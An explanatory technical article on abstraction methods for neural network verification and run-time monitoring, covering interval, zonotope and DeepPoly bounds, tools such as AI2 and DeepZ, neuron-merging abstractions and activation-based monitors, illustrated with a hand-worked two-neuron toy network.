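# Abstraction methods for neural networks in verification and run-time monitoring

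## What it means to abstract a neural network

An abstraction of a neural network, or abstract model, is a simpler object that stands in for the network. It might be a range that contains every output the network can produce, a second network with fewer neurons, or a compact summary of how the network behaved on its training data. Each abstract model has a stated relation to the original network, and that relation determines what one can conclude from the model. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. Researchers applied it to neural networks because engineers now use networks in cars and aircraft systems, and even modest networks are too large to analyse directly.

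### A network small enough to work out by hand

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a ReLU neuron as a switch that is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. A classification network has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output, so outputs of (0.8, 0.2) mean class 1 and (0.3, 0.7) mean class 2.

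Here is a toy network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and an output that adds them:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The output cannot fall below 0, because neither ReLU can. For the upper end, go through the on/off combinations of the two neurons:

- Both on: the output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- Only the first on: the output is x1 + x2, at most 2.
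- Only the second on: the output is x1 − x2, again at most 2.
- Both off: the output is 0.

So N never exceeds 2. The input (t, 0) gives 2t for every t from 0 to 1, so the true output range is exactly 0 to 2.

This argument is exact, but it scales badly. Two neurons have four on/off combinations, and 300 have up to 2^300. Exact verification tools skip most combinations in practice, but the problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that Reluplex, an early exact solver for ReLU networks, needed several hours on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance and over two days in one case.

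### Why testing does not settle the question

Running the network on sample inputs takes much less computation, but it can miss violations. For example, the claim that the toy network's output always stays below 1.99 is false, but the inputs that violate it fill only about a quarter of one percent of the input square, in a thin strip where x1 is close to 1. A hundred random tests have more than a 75% chance of missing that strip entirely. A single failed test refutes a claim about all inputs, but passing tests can't prove it, however many there are.

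The gap is much worse in real networks, which have far more than two inputs. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) consider an image of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels are already nearly white, and ask whether any way of brightening those pixels could change the predicted digit. With pixel values stored as 64-bit numbers, there are more than 10^1154 such images, far too many to run through the network.

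What should one try to prove, then? Full correctness is out of reach, since no one can write down mathematically what counts as a picture of a cat (as Albarghouthi points out, this is why people train networks for the job in the first place). Researchers instead pick narrower properties that they can state exactly. The most studied is robustness. Fix a network f, a known input c and a distance ε. The robustness query asks whether

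class(f(x)) = class(f(c)) for every x with |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε in every coordinate i.

In Albarghouthi's running example, c is an image of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. A counterexample is an x within that distance of c that the network assigns to a different class. A positive answer covers infinitely many images, but only images close to c, so checking around another image requires a separate query.

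Robustness is one case of a more general property, that f(x) lies in a set C for every x in a set X. Another case, for the collision-avoidance networks, is that the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and slow while one's own aircraft is fast. These networks choose the action with the lowest score.

Using a single output in the toy network loses little generality. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) reduces questions about several outputs to questions about one by adding a few neurons. For robustness, one added neuron per rival class computes ReLU(rival's score − right class's score), and the new output is the sum of these neurons. The sum is above zero exactly when some rival outscores the right class, so a method that bounds a single output from above can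 also answer the robustness query of whether the class can change.

### The idea from program analysis

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a general theory of how to approximate what a program does. Urban and Miné explain it in steps, starting with a full record of every possible run of a program, with each memory state in order. They then drop the order and keep only the set of values that a variable can have at each point in the program. This set can no longer show which events happen before others, but it still shows exactly whether a bad state can ever occur. Next, they replace each set with its smallest and largest members, which are easy to store and calculate with. The range between them can include values that the program never produces, so if the variable skips the value 4, the analysis can no longer prove it.

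For a neural network, the concrete object is a set of inputs, usually infinite. An abstract description A is something a computer can store, such as a lower and an upper bound, and γ(A) denotes the set of points that A stands for. An abstract version f# of a function f turns descriptions into descriptions. It is sound if

f(x) ∈ γ(f#(A)) for every x ∈ γ(A).

An abstract version of a function f is sound if its output description covers every value f can produce from the points in the input description. If the abstract version of each layer is sound, then running them in sequence is sound for the whole network. Researchers therefore need only one soundness proof per type of layer, however deep the network is.

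A sound analysis may not be very precise, as the toy network shows. Each hidden neuron's sum lies between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 2. Bounding the two neurons separately therefore gives a range of 0 to 4 for the network's output. This range is sound because it contains the true range of 0 to 2, whereas a range of 0 to 1.5 would be closer but unsound. It is too wide because the first neuron reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and the second only when x2 = −1, and the separate bounds ignore that conflict. The range 0 to 4 proves that the output never exceeds 5, but the analysis cannot confirm that it never exceeds 3, which is also true, and reports a possible violation. Program analysts call this a false alarm.

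The remedy is to refine the abstraction, that is, to make it more precise and try again. One way is to cut the range of x2 in half. When x2 is between 0 and 1, the first neuron is still at most 2 but the second is now at most 1, for a total of 3. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so two runs prove the claim that one run could not. In general, pieces of width w give an upper bound of 2 + w, so each halving of the error doubles the number of runs, and no finite number of pieces proves the true bound of 2. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Urban and Miné note that automatic refinement, which Microsoft has used to check Windows device drivers, sometimes never terminates. Another way to refine is to switch to a richer description, such as a zonotope, which unlike a box (one range per dimension) can record that two values rise and fall together. This adds fewer spurious points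 but takes more computation.

No method can eliminate false alarms for programs in general. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction by Patrick Cousot of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, describes unsound tools as easy to design, sound tools that always finish as much harder, and complete tools, which would never raise a false alarm, as impossible. Feedforward networks are easier to analyze because they have no open-ended loops. A ReLU network also has finitely many on/off combinations, so an exact answer can always be found in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. False alarms can also be rare in practice. Astrée, an abstract interpreter for aircraft control software, raises very few on programs of a few million lines, though it combines more than 40 kinds of abstract description to do so.

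Many proofs about networks, including exact ones, assume real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. A tool that ignores rounding therefore proves a property of a function slightly different from the one the deployed network computes.

### Values, structure and recorded behaviour

Researchers apply abstraction to three different things, and the word "sound" does not mean the same for all of them.

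Some methods abstract the values that flow through the network and leave the network itself unchanged. The analysis passes a description of a whole input set through the network, layer by layer. Gehr and colleagues used a single shape to capture every brightened version of an image of a handwritten 8. In one pass through their analyser, AI2, they proved that a convolutional network labels all of these images as 8. The proof covers every image in the starting set, most of which no one will ever generate.

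Abstraction can also simplify the network's structure. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons to obtain a smaller network N̄, built so that N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x. If N̄ never exceeds some limit, neither does N, so a verification tool can do the demanding computation on the smaller network. If the tool finds an input that breaks the limit on N̄, one runs the original network on it. If the original also breaks the limit, the property is false. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious and some merged neurons need to be split again. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this loop using a verification toolbox called CORA, and its abstract model need not have the form of a standard neural network.

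The third object of abstraction is the network's recorded behaviour. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run a trained network on its training data, collect the values at a layer near the output, group them by class, and draw boxes around them. The boxes cover every recorded value but, by design, not everything the network can do.

Given the inputs (0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.2), the toy network outputs 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8. The range 0.4 to 1.0 covers these recorded outputs but not the outputs for all inputs between −1 and 1, which can be as low as 0 or as high as 2. If the three inputs are typical of what the network should meet in use, however, an output of 1.8 suggests that the input is unusual. For any finite record, Henzinger and colleagues prove only that their program never rejects an input that was used to build the boxes. If the boxes have grown so far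 that no further input of a known class would enlarge them, every rejection means that the input does not belong to the predicted class. Even then, a value inside a box does not show whether the input belongs to that class.

Abstractions of values and of structure usually aim to be sound for untested inputs, unlike most abstractions of recorded behaviour. A structural abstraction may not be sound for such inputs if it merges neurons only because they acted alike on a sample.

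### What the abstract model is for

These technical choices reflect a disagreement about purpose. Gehr and colleagues and Elboher and colleagues want to prove properties of a network before it is deployed. In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) want the abstract model to resemble the network. They cluster neurons that behave similarly on some inputs, aim to shrink the network without losing accuracy, and then ask how verification results on the small network transfer back to the large one. Henzinger and colleagues want to watch a network in use, with a monitor that can output "do not know", whereas the network must always output a class. Researchers who distil a network's activation patterns into a lookup store or an automaton can use that model to assign the class in place of the network.

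A model that suits one purpose can be useless for another. The toy network's range of 0 to 4 can support proofs, but a monitor that used it would never reject anything. The range 0.4 to 1.0 could be used for monitoring but not for proofs. When the goal is for a small network to resemble a large one, the two would ideally give the same class on every possible input, but Albarghouthi calls this highly unlikely in practice. It is also unnecessary, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise. He suggests requiring agreement only near a chosen set of real images, which leaves open how to choose the set.

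Verification and monitoring still share methods. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) starts from the practice, routine in verification, of describing many points by a few constraints. It chooses boxes over zonotopes and polyhedra because a monitor needs shapes that are efficient to store, construct and look up, and that make it easy to control how coarse the description is.

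Surveys of the field classify its methods from the perspective of verification. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) covers ten years of work at formal verification conferences and divides it into techniques that verify networks and techniques that abstract them so that larger networks can be verified. *A review of abstraction methods towards verifying neural networks* (Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues) divides abstraction methods into those that replace the activation function with something easier to analyse, such as straight lines that bound ReLU from above and below, and those that reduce the size of the model. This division is close to the one between values and structure. Neither survey has an obvious category for monitors built from recorded behaviour, even though monitors use the same boxes as verification methods.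 Křetínský's research group, the LiVe Lab at Masaryk University, works on both verification and monitoring but lists them as separate areas, with smaller networks used for verification and neuron activations used for run-time monitoring.

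## Proving properties by running a network on sets of inputs

Abstract interpretation passes a description of a whole set of inputs through the unchanged network. Because each step is sound, a property that holds for every point in the final description also holds for every output the network can produce from those inputs.

### What one pass can prove

Attacking a network, like testing it, cannot give this kind of assurance. An attacker searches near a known input for one that the network misclassifies, but the search can miss such an input even if one exists. Gehr and colleagues studied a standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, on a picture of a handwritten 0. The attack calculates a direction in which to change the pixels and takes a step of size ε in that direction. With ε = 0.3, it made an ordinary network classify the picture as a 9. For a second network, trained to resist attacks,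 they proved that no such step with ε between 0 and 0.3 changes the answer. The infinitely many pictures these steps produce form a line segment, so a single description covers them all.

Urban and Miné note that DO-178C, the international standard for aircraft software, has allowed formal methods to count towards certification since the 2010s, with an emphasis on sound ones. They conclude from the tools used in industry that engineers of safety-critical software want verification to be automatic and sound, even when rounding of numbers is taken into account. Abstract interpretation can be both automatic and sound. The user doesn't have to annotate the code, as in deductive proof, or build a simplified model by hand, as in classic model checking. The analysis always finishes, and its only possible errors are false alarms.

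In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call abstract interpretation the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks efficiently. Singh led the work on two of the tools described below, so this is an insider's judgement.

How much a pass can prove depends on the kind of description. Three kinds have become standard, and all three can be tried by hand on the toy network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1.

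### Intervals

The simplest description is a box, which gives each value a lower bound l and an upper bound u. A neuron first computes a weighted sum z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound:

lower(z) = b + (sum of wj·lj over positive wj) + (sum of wj·uj over negative wj)

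upper(z) = b + (sum of wj·uj over positive wj) + (sum of wj·lj over negative wj)

ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends:

[l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

This takes about as much work as running the network twice. On the toy network, these rules give the same range of 0 to 4 as before.

Each of these steps gives the tightest possible range when its inputs vary independently, but values inside a network rarely do, because they all depend on the same network inputs. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for x − x, even though x − x is always 0. The same overestimation happens on a smaller scale whenever two neurons share an input and a later neuron combines them.

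### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared inputs. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns called noise symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1:

x = a0 + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + … + ap·ep

The range of x is a0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of a1 to ap. Different neurons can share noise symbols, so the description can capture that two values rise and fall together. A weighted sum of such expressions has the same form, so the linear step is exact. For example, all the terms in x − x cancel and the result is 0.

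Gehr and colleagues illustrate the gain with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a layer whose first output is 2·x1 − x2. The claim to prove is that this output is never below −2. On the four points it is never below −1, so the claim is true. The smallest box around the points has x1 from 0 to 2 and x2 from 1 to 3, which allows the output to reach −3, and the proof fails. They also cover the points with the zonotope

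x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3

The output is then 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3, which is at least −2, and the proof succeeds.

ReLU causes the difficulty. If a neuron's sum cannot be negative, ReLU leaves the expression unchanged, and if the sum cannot be positive, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. But if the range of the sum crosses zero, the graph of ReLU bends inside that range, and an expression of the form above can only describe straight lines. The analysis has to enclose that part of the graph in a straight-edged shape, which always includes points that are not on the graph.

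Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, present a tool called DeepZ that covers the bend with a parallelogram. It has two vertical sides, at l and u, and two parallel sides of slope λ. They prove that the area is smallest with the following rule, for l < 0 < u:

λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2·(u − l))

ReLU(x) becomes λ·x + μ + μ·e_new

The new noise symbol e_new stands for the unknown position between the two sloping sides.

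For the toy network, set x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The two sums are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Each ranges from −2 to 2, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, and the ReLU outputs become

first neuron: 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

second neuron: 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

Adding them gives e1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which ranges from −1 to 3. The two e2 terms cancel because a change in x2 that raises one sum lowers the other. The interval analysis did not account for this, so its upper bound was 4.

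The lower bound, however, is worse than before. It is −1, although a sum of two ReLU outputs cannot be negative, because the parallelogram extends below zero on its left side. So zonotopes don't always give tighter bounds than intervals. A tool can compute both ranges and keep the overlap, here 0 to 3, since the true output must lie in both.

### Linear bounds for each neuron

A year later, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which drops the requirement that the upper and lower edges be parallel. DeepPoly gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, both written in terms of earlier neurons, along with a numerical lower and upper bound. Storing at most two linear constraints per neuron avoids the exponential growth that can occur with general polyhedra, which allow any number of constraints.

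For the linear step, the weighted sum itself serves as both bounds, so nothing is lost. For a ReLU neuron y = ReLU(x) whose input range crosses zero, the upper bound is the straight line through the two ends of the graph:

y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

Both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are valid lower bounds. DeepPoly keeps only the one that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line, which is y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. Keeping both would be tighter for that neuron, but each later calculation would then have two options for every such neuron, so the number of combinations would double with each one.

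DeepPoly's triangle never has a larger area than DeepZ's parallelogram. The parallelogram has area u·(−l), and the triangle has area ½(u − l)·min(u, −l). The two are equal only when the range is symmetric around zero. For a range of −1 to 9, the parallelogram's area is 9 and the triangle's is 5. For the toy network's range of −2 to 2, both areas are 4, so this example understates the difference.

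To find a numerical bound for a later neuron, the analysis works backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each earlier neuron that has a positive coefficient with that neuron's upper expression, and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower expression. It repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. For the toy network, each ReLU output is at most half its input plus 1, so

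N ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Both neurons have u = −l, so DeepPoly uses 0 as their lower bound. This gives N ≥ 0, so the range is 0 to 3. Adding the two numerical upper bounds, 2 and 2, instead of substituting would give an upper bound of 4 again. If DeepPoly had instead used y ≥ x for both neurons, the result would have been N ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2.

Working backwards also helps to compare classes. The worked example in the DeepPoly paper contains the toy network followed by another layer, whose two ReLU outputs are here called p and q. The final scores are p + q + 1 for one class and q for the other. Their computed ranges, 1 to 5.5 and 0 to 2, overlap, so they do not show which class wins. But the first score exceeds the second by p + 1, and p cannot be negative, so the first class wins on every input in the set.

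### What the toy network's bounds can and cannot prove

Suppose one wants to prove that the output never exceeds 3.5, or the stronger claim that it never exceeds 2.5. Both are true.

| Description | Range for N | "At most 3.5" | "At most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | not proved | not proved |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ rule) | −1 to 3 | proved | not proved |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly rule) | 0 to 3 | proved | not proved |
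| Exact | 0 to 2 | true | true |

The input (1, 0) shows why the analysis can't prove a bound of 2.5. Both sums are 1, so each neuron outputs 1 and the total is 2. But the upper line allows each neuron to output 0.5·1 + 1 = 1.5, for a total of 3. No other straight line does better, because the line through ReLU's values at −2 and 2 is the lowest one that stays above ReLU between those points. Zonotopes have the same upper edge, so they also give a bound of 3.

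No method that bounds the two neurons separately with straight lines over the whole input square can improve on that bound. A tighter bound requires describing several neurons jointly, splitting neurons into their on and off cases, or starting from smaller sets of inputs. For this network, four interval runs, each covering a quarter of the range of x2, are enough to prove a bound of 2.5. Splitting the input set is much less practical for an image with 784 pixels, since halving the range of every pixel would produce 2^784 pieces.

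### AI2 and the tools that replaced it

This line of work began in its present form with AI2 in 2018. Pulina and Tacchella had verified a network by abstraction and refinement in 2010 but, as Gehr and colleagues point out, showed success only on a network with 6 neurons. AI2 handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons.

AI2 is designed to work with many types of description. Gehr and colleagues rewrite the whole network as a chain of linear maps and case distinctions. A convolutional layer becomes a linear map with a very large matrix, followed by ReLU, which has two cases, positive and negative. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, has one case for each value that might be the largest. AI2 can then use any type of description as long as one can apply a linear map to it, cut it with a linear condition, and cover two pieces with one new shape.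 It could therefore use existing software for boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra, and a general theorem guarantees soundness for all of them.

For each ReLU neuron whose range crosses zero, AI2 cuts the zonotope in two at zero, flattens the negative part onto zero, and covers both parts with a new zonotope. Cutting adds spurious points because the pieces are generally not zonotopes, and covering adds more. To reduce the number of spurious points, AI2 can keep several zonotopes instead of one, up to a fixed limit. When there are more than the limit, it merges the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres.

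Gehr and colleagues tested networks on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They picked ten images from each and asked whether brightening the nearly white pixels, each by a different amount, could change the class. With six levels of brightening, this gave 60 properties to check per network. How many they could prove depended heavily on how they described the sets of inputs. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, they proved 11 properties using boxes and 43 using single zonotopes. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, they proved 25 using boxes and 35 using single zonotopes. Using sets of up to 64 zonotopes, they proved still more on both networks. Polyhedra, the most precise option, took several days on the smallest networks.

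They also ran Reluplex, the exact solver, with a limit of one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, AI2 and Reluplex proved roughly the same properties. On an MNIST network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with sets of 64 zonotopes proved 57 of 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network, Reluplex proved none, but it found counterexamples to some properties. AI2 cannot find counterexamples, because a property it fails to prove may still hold.

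Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare defences against attacks. For 20 random images, they looked for the largest step of the fast gradient sign attack that they could prove harmless. The average was 0.026 for an ordinary MNIST network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two networks with defences against this attack, and 0.209 for a network trained against a stronger attack that takes many small steps. These are lower limits on the networks' real robustness, so a network could score badly because the attack works or because the bounds computed for it are loose. Still, the gap between 0.042 and 0.209 is evidence that the defences differ in more than their resistance to known attacks.

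Ten images per collection is a small sample, and brightening is a mild test for MNIST, where most pixels are black and stay fixed. In the picture of a handwritten 8 that Gehr and colleagues analysed, only 84 of 784 pixels could change. The usual robustness query lets every pixel change, and AI2 did less well on it. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues found AI2 much slower and less precise than DeepZ. They attribute this to AI2's general-purpose ReLU step, especially the operation that covers two zonotopes with one. DeepZ's rule avoids that operation, and its time per neuron grows only linearly with the number of noise symbols.

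DeepZ then handled much larger networks than AI2 had. On an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved 97% of the robustness properties for ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. However, this network was trained with a method that uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to verify. The share of properties proved also fell quickly as the input sets grew. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained in the same way, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 hidden neurons, it proved half of the properties at a smaller ε of 0.006.

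DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors. It replaces every coefficient in a zonotope with a tiny interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so that the result covers every value the computer's arithmetic could produce. DeepPoly gives the same guarantee. Proofs from these tools therefore apply to the network as it actually runs, which is what Urban and Miné's engineers want.

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly on rotated images, which are harder to describe because every pixel changes in a coordinated way. A single description of all rotations up to some angle was too loose, so they split the range into small intervals, proved the property for each interval and combined the results. They report that this was the first proof of robustness to rotations that use linear interpolation.

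By 2025, researchers had moved on from AI2 to DeepPoly and the CROWN family of tools. Both compute linear bounds, and the CROWN tools combine these with case splitting when the first pass fails. Like AI2, they carry a set through the network layer by layer, but they handle ReLU differently.

### Activation functions that the network learns

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the rules above fit on one line. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks don't allow such short rules because each unit has its own curved activation function, which changes during training. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* that tools such as DeepPoly and CROWN can give coarse bounds when a curve both rises and falls over a wide input range. They say that plain intervals are the only existing method that applies to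 these networks without further work.

Their solution is to replace each curve with a chain of straight segments and a bound on the error. More segments give a smaller error but make the later verification slower, so the question is where to spend them. For each unit i, they compute the smallest achievable error e_i for every number of segments. They then show that the error of the whole network satisfies

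|N(x) − N̂(x)| ≤ S1·e1 + S2·e2 + … + Sn·en

where N̂ is the network with segments in place of curves, and S_i measures how much an error at unit i can grow on its way to the output. Minimising the right-hand side under a fixed total number of segments is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard in general, but a standard algorithm solves it quickly when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are here. Finally, an optimisation solver finds the range of the network's output, with the error at each unit as an extra unknown. The allocation depends only on the network, so one can reuse it for any number of queries.

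Schwartz and colleagues compared this with giving every unit the same number of segments. They tested 13 networks with 20 to about 22,000 trained parameters, using an average of five segments per unit. Optimising narrowed the output range for ten networks, left it unchanged for one, and widened it for two. For the largest network, a weather model, the width fell from 0.877 to 0.691 when each input could vary by 0.1 either way. For the two networks that did worse, one of which controls a prosthesis, the optimised ranges were even wider than those from plain intervals. This is probably because the formula above bounds the worst case at each unit and ignores errors that cancel out, so it can assign segments to the wrong units. Another network, with 53,200 parameters, was too large for the solver, which reached its 1,000-second limit for all but the smallest numbers of segments.

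The program measures the error of each segment at 1,000 sample points along the curve, and the error could be larger between those points. Schwartz and colleagues derive a correction for this but left it out of the program because it was negligible in the cases they checked by hand. It may well be negligible in general, but without it the computed ranges are very good estimates rather than proven bounds.

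### Counting some errors as tolerable

A proof often fails because two output ranges overlap. In a road-sign example from *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025), the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4, so either could be higher. The usual remedy is to refine the analysis until the ranges no longer overlap. Marzari and colleagues instead change the property they check at the output.

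They first discard every class that cannot win because its upper bound is no higher than another class's lower bound. They then check whether the remaining classes all belong to one group that the analyst has declared tolerable. For example, "stop" and "yield" might both be in the group "critical safety signs", while "50 mph" is not. If only "stop" and "yield" remain, the network is what they call abstract safe, because it may confuse the two signs but cannot mistake either for a speed limit. Groups can contain smaller groups, so the analyst can ask how serious the worst possible error is.

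They tested this on 50 CIFAR-10 queries, with a limit of 100 seconds each, using a CROWN tool to do the verification. They tried the ten exact classes, then four groups (two of animals and two of vehicles), and then only animals against vehicles. These are the results when each pixel could change by 2/255:

| Question | Exact class proved | Only the group proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
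| Ten classes | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| Four groups | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

So most of the violations were confusions within a group. The coarser queries were also easier to answer, and the number that timed out fell from 12 to 4. But Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is still NP-complete, so it is as hard as before in the worst case.

Grouping the classes weakens the property being verified without making the network more robust, and the value of the result depends on the choice of groups. In this experiment, horses count as both animals and land vehicles, so classifying a truck as a horse is treated as a tolerable error. Marzari and colleagues accept that the groups depend on the analyst's judgement. They also agree that classifying a "stop" sign as "yield" is an error, and suggest that a vehicle could slow down and stop whenever it detects any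 critical sign. That would make the error harmless, but the safety argument would then depend on the vehicle's behaviour as well as on the network.

A second experiment used a simulated robot that must follow a person without bumping into them. The groups were a preferred range of speed and turning and a wider range that was still acceptable. When the person walked towards the robot, a bright patch on the camera image or slight noise across all inputs led to acceptable movements, but a patch of dead pixels led to unsafe ones. This ranking helps an engineer decide what to fix first, whereas an ordinary yes-or-no check would have marked all three as failures.

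### Probabilities in place of guarantees

All of these methods treat every input in the set as equally important, however unlikely it is. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, instead study how probability spreads through the network, from how often each input occurs to how often each output occurs. They say the result describes the average case and is not safe in the sense that classical abstract interpretation is.

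The method divides the possible values into cells and stores one probability per cell. To pass a layer, it spreads each cell's probability evenly over the points in the cell, applies the layer to those points, and adds up the probabilities that land in each new cell. In symbols, the abstract layer is

f# = A′·f·G

where G does the spreading, f is the layer acting on probabilities, and A′ does the adding up. The approximation comes from G, since the points in a cell may not really be equally likely. In a small example, two inputs take whole-number values from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and two ReLU neurons both compute their sum. The cells are "negative", "zero" and "positive". After the layer, both neurons are zero with probability 4/7 and both are positive with probability 3/7.

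For a realistic case, Zhang and Wiklicky used a convolutional MNIST network with 887,530 parameters. They divided the image into 16 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and made each block entirely dark or bright, which leaves 2^16 = 65,536 possible images. They used the training images to estimate how common each one is. They found, for example, that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to classify the image as a 3, and a bright bottom-right corner makes it more likely to choose 2 or 9.

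This example illustrates the method more than it tests it, because Zhang and Wiklicky do not measure how well the probabilities match the network's behaviour on real digits, and a picture made of 16 solid blocks looks very little like handwriting. The approach also serves a different purpose from a robustness query. For example, the toy network's output rarely exceeds 1.99 on random inputs. Knowing how rarely helps estimate how often a system will fail by chance, but it offers no protection against an attacker, who can choose x1 = 1.

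## Proving properties on a smaller network that bounds the original

One can shrink the network first and verify the smaller one, instead of passing sets of inputs through the full network. This can reduce the work for exact verification tools, which fix each ReLU neuron as on or off. Once every neuron is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. When the tool can't determine a neuron's state, it tries both, so in the worst case removing ten neurons cuts the work by a factor of about a thousand.

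Tools skip most cases in practice, so the saving from using a smaller network is hard to predict. A property proved for the smaller network must also hold for the original, so Elboher and colleagues build a network N̄ whose output is never below that of the original, N.

### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

The basic step replaces two neurons in the same layer with one. Any error this introduces must raise the network's output, and whether that requires a higher or lower value from the merged neuron differs from neuron to neuron. Averaging the two neurons' weights would not work, because the new network's output would be too high on some inputs and too low on others.

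A neuron is *increasing* if raising its value can only raise the network's output, and *decreasing* if lowering its value can only raise the output. The classification starts at the output neuron, which is increasing by definition, and proceeds backwards layer by layer. A link pushes the output up if it has a positive weight and leads to an increasing neuron, or a negative weight and leads to a decreasing neuron. Any other link pushes the output down.

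Many neurons have links of both kinds. The method splits each such neuron into copies with the same incoming weights, so every copy computes the same value as the original. It divides the original's outgoing links among the copies so that each copy affects the output in only one direction. The network still computes the same function but is now larger.

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with three outgoing links: weight 2 to an increasing neuron, weight 4 to a decreasing neuron, and weight −1 to an increasing neuron. The first link pushes the output up and the other two push it down, so two copies of the neuron are enough. Elboher and colleagues also require all the outgoing weights of a copy to have the same sign, which takes three copies here and up to four in general. Under that requirement, a network with 300 hidden neurons can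 grow to 1,200 before any merging starts.

### The merge rule and why it is sound

To merge two increasing neurons v and v′, take the larger of their two incoming weights from each earlier neuron, and add their outgoing weights to each later neuron. For two decreasing neurons, take the smaller incoming weight instead. If the earlier neurons have the values h1, …, hn, the new neuron m that replaces two increasing ones computes

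m = ReLU(max(w1, w1′)·h1 + … + max(wn, wn′)·hn)

The values h1 to hn are outputs of ReLU neurons, so they are never negative. Replacing a weight with a larger one therefore cannot lower the sum, so m is at least as large as both v and v′. A later neuron that used to receive a·v + a′·v′ now receives (a + a′)·m, which is at least as much as before if a and a′ are positive, and at most as much if they are negative. Since v and v′ are increasing, their positive weights lead only to increasing neurons and their negative weights only to decreasing ones. Neither change can lower the network's output.

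One can repeat the step until each hidden layer has at most one neuron of each kind. Elboher and colleagues use four kinds, so at most four neurons remain in each hidden layer.

Take the toy network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), this time with inputs from 0 to 1. Both hidden neurons have an outgoing weight of 1, so both are increasing and neither needs splitting. The larger incoming weights are 1 for x1 and, since the choice is between 1 and −1, also 1 for x2. The outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is

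N̄(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2)

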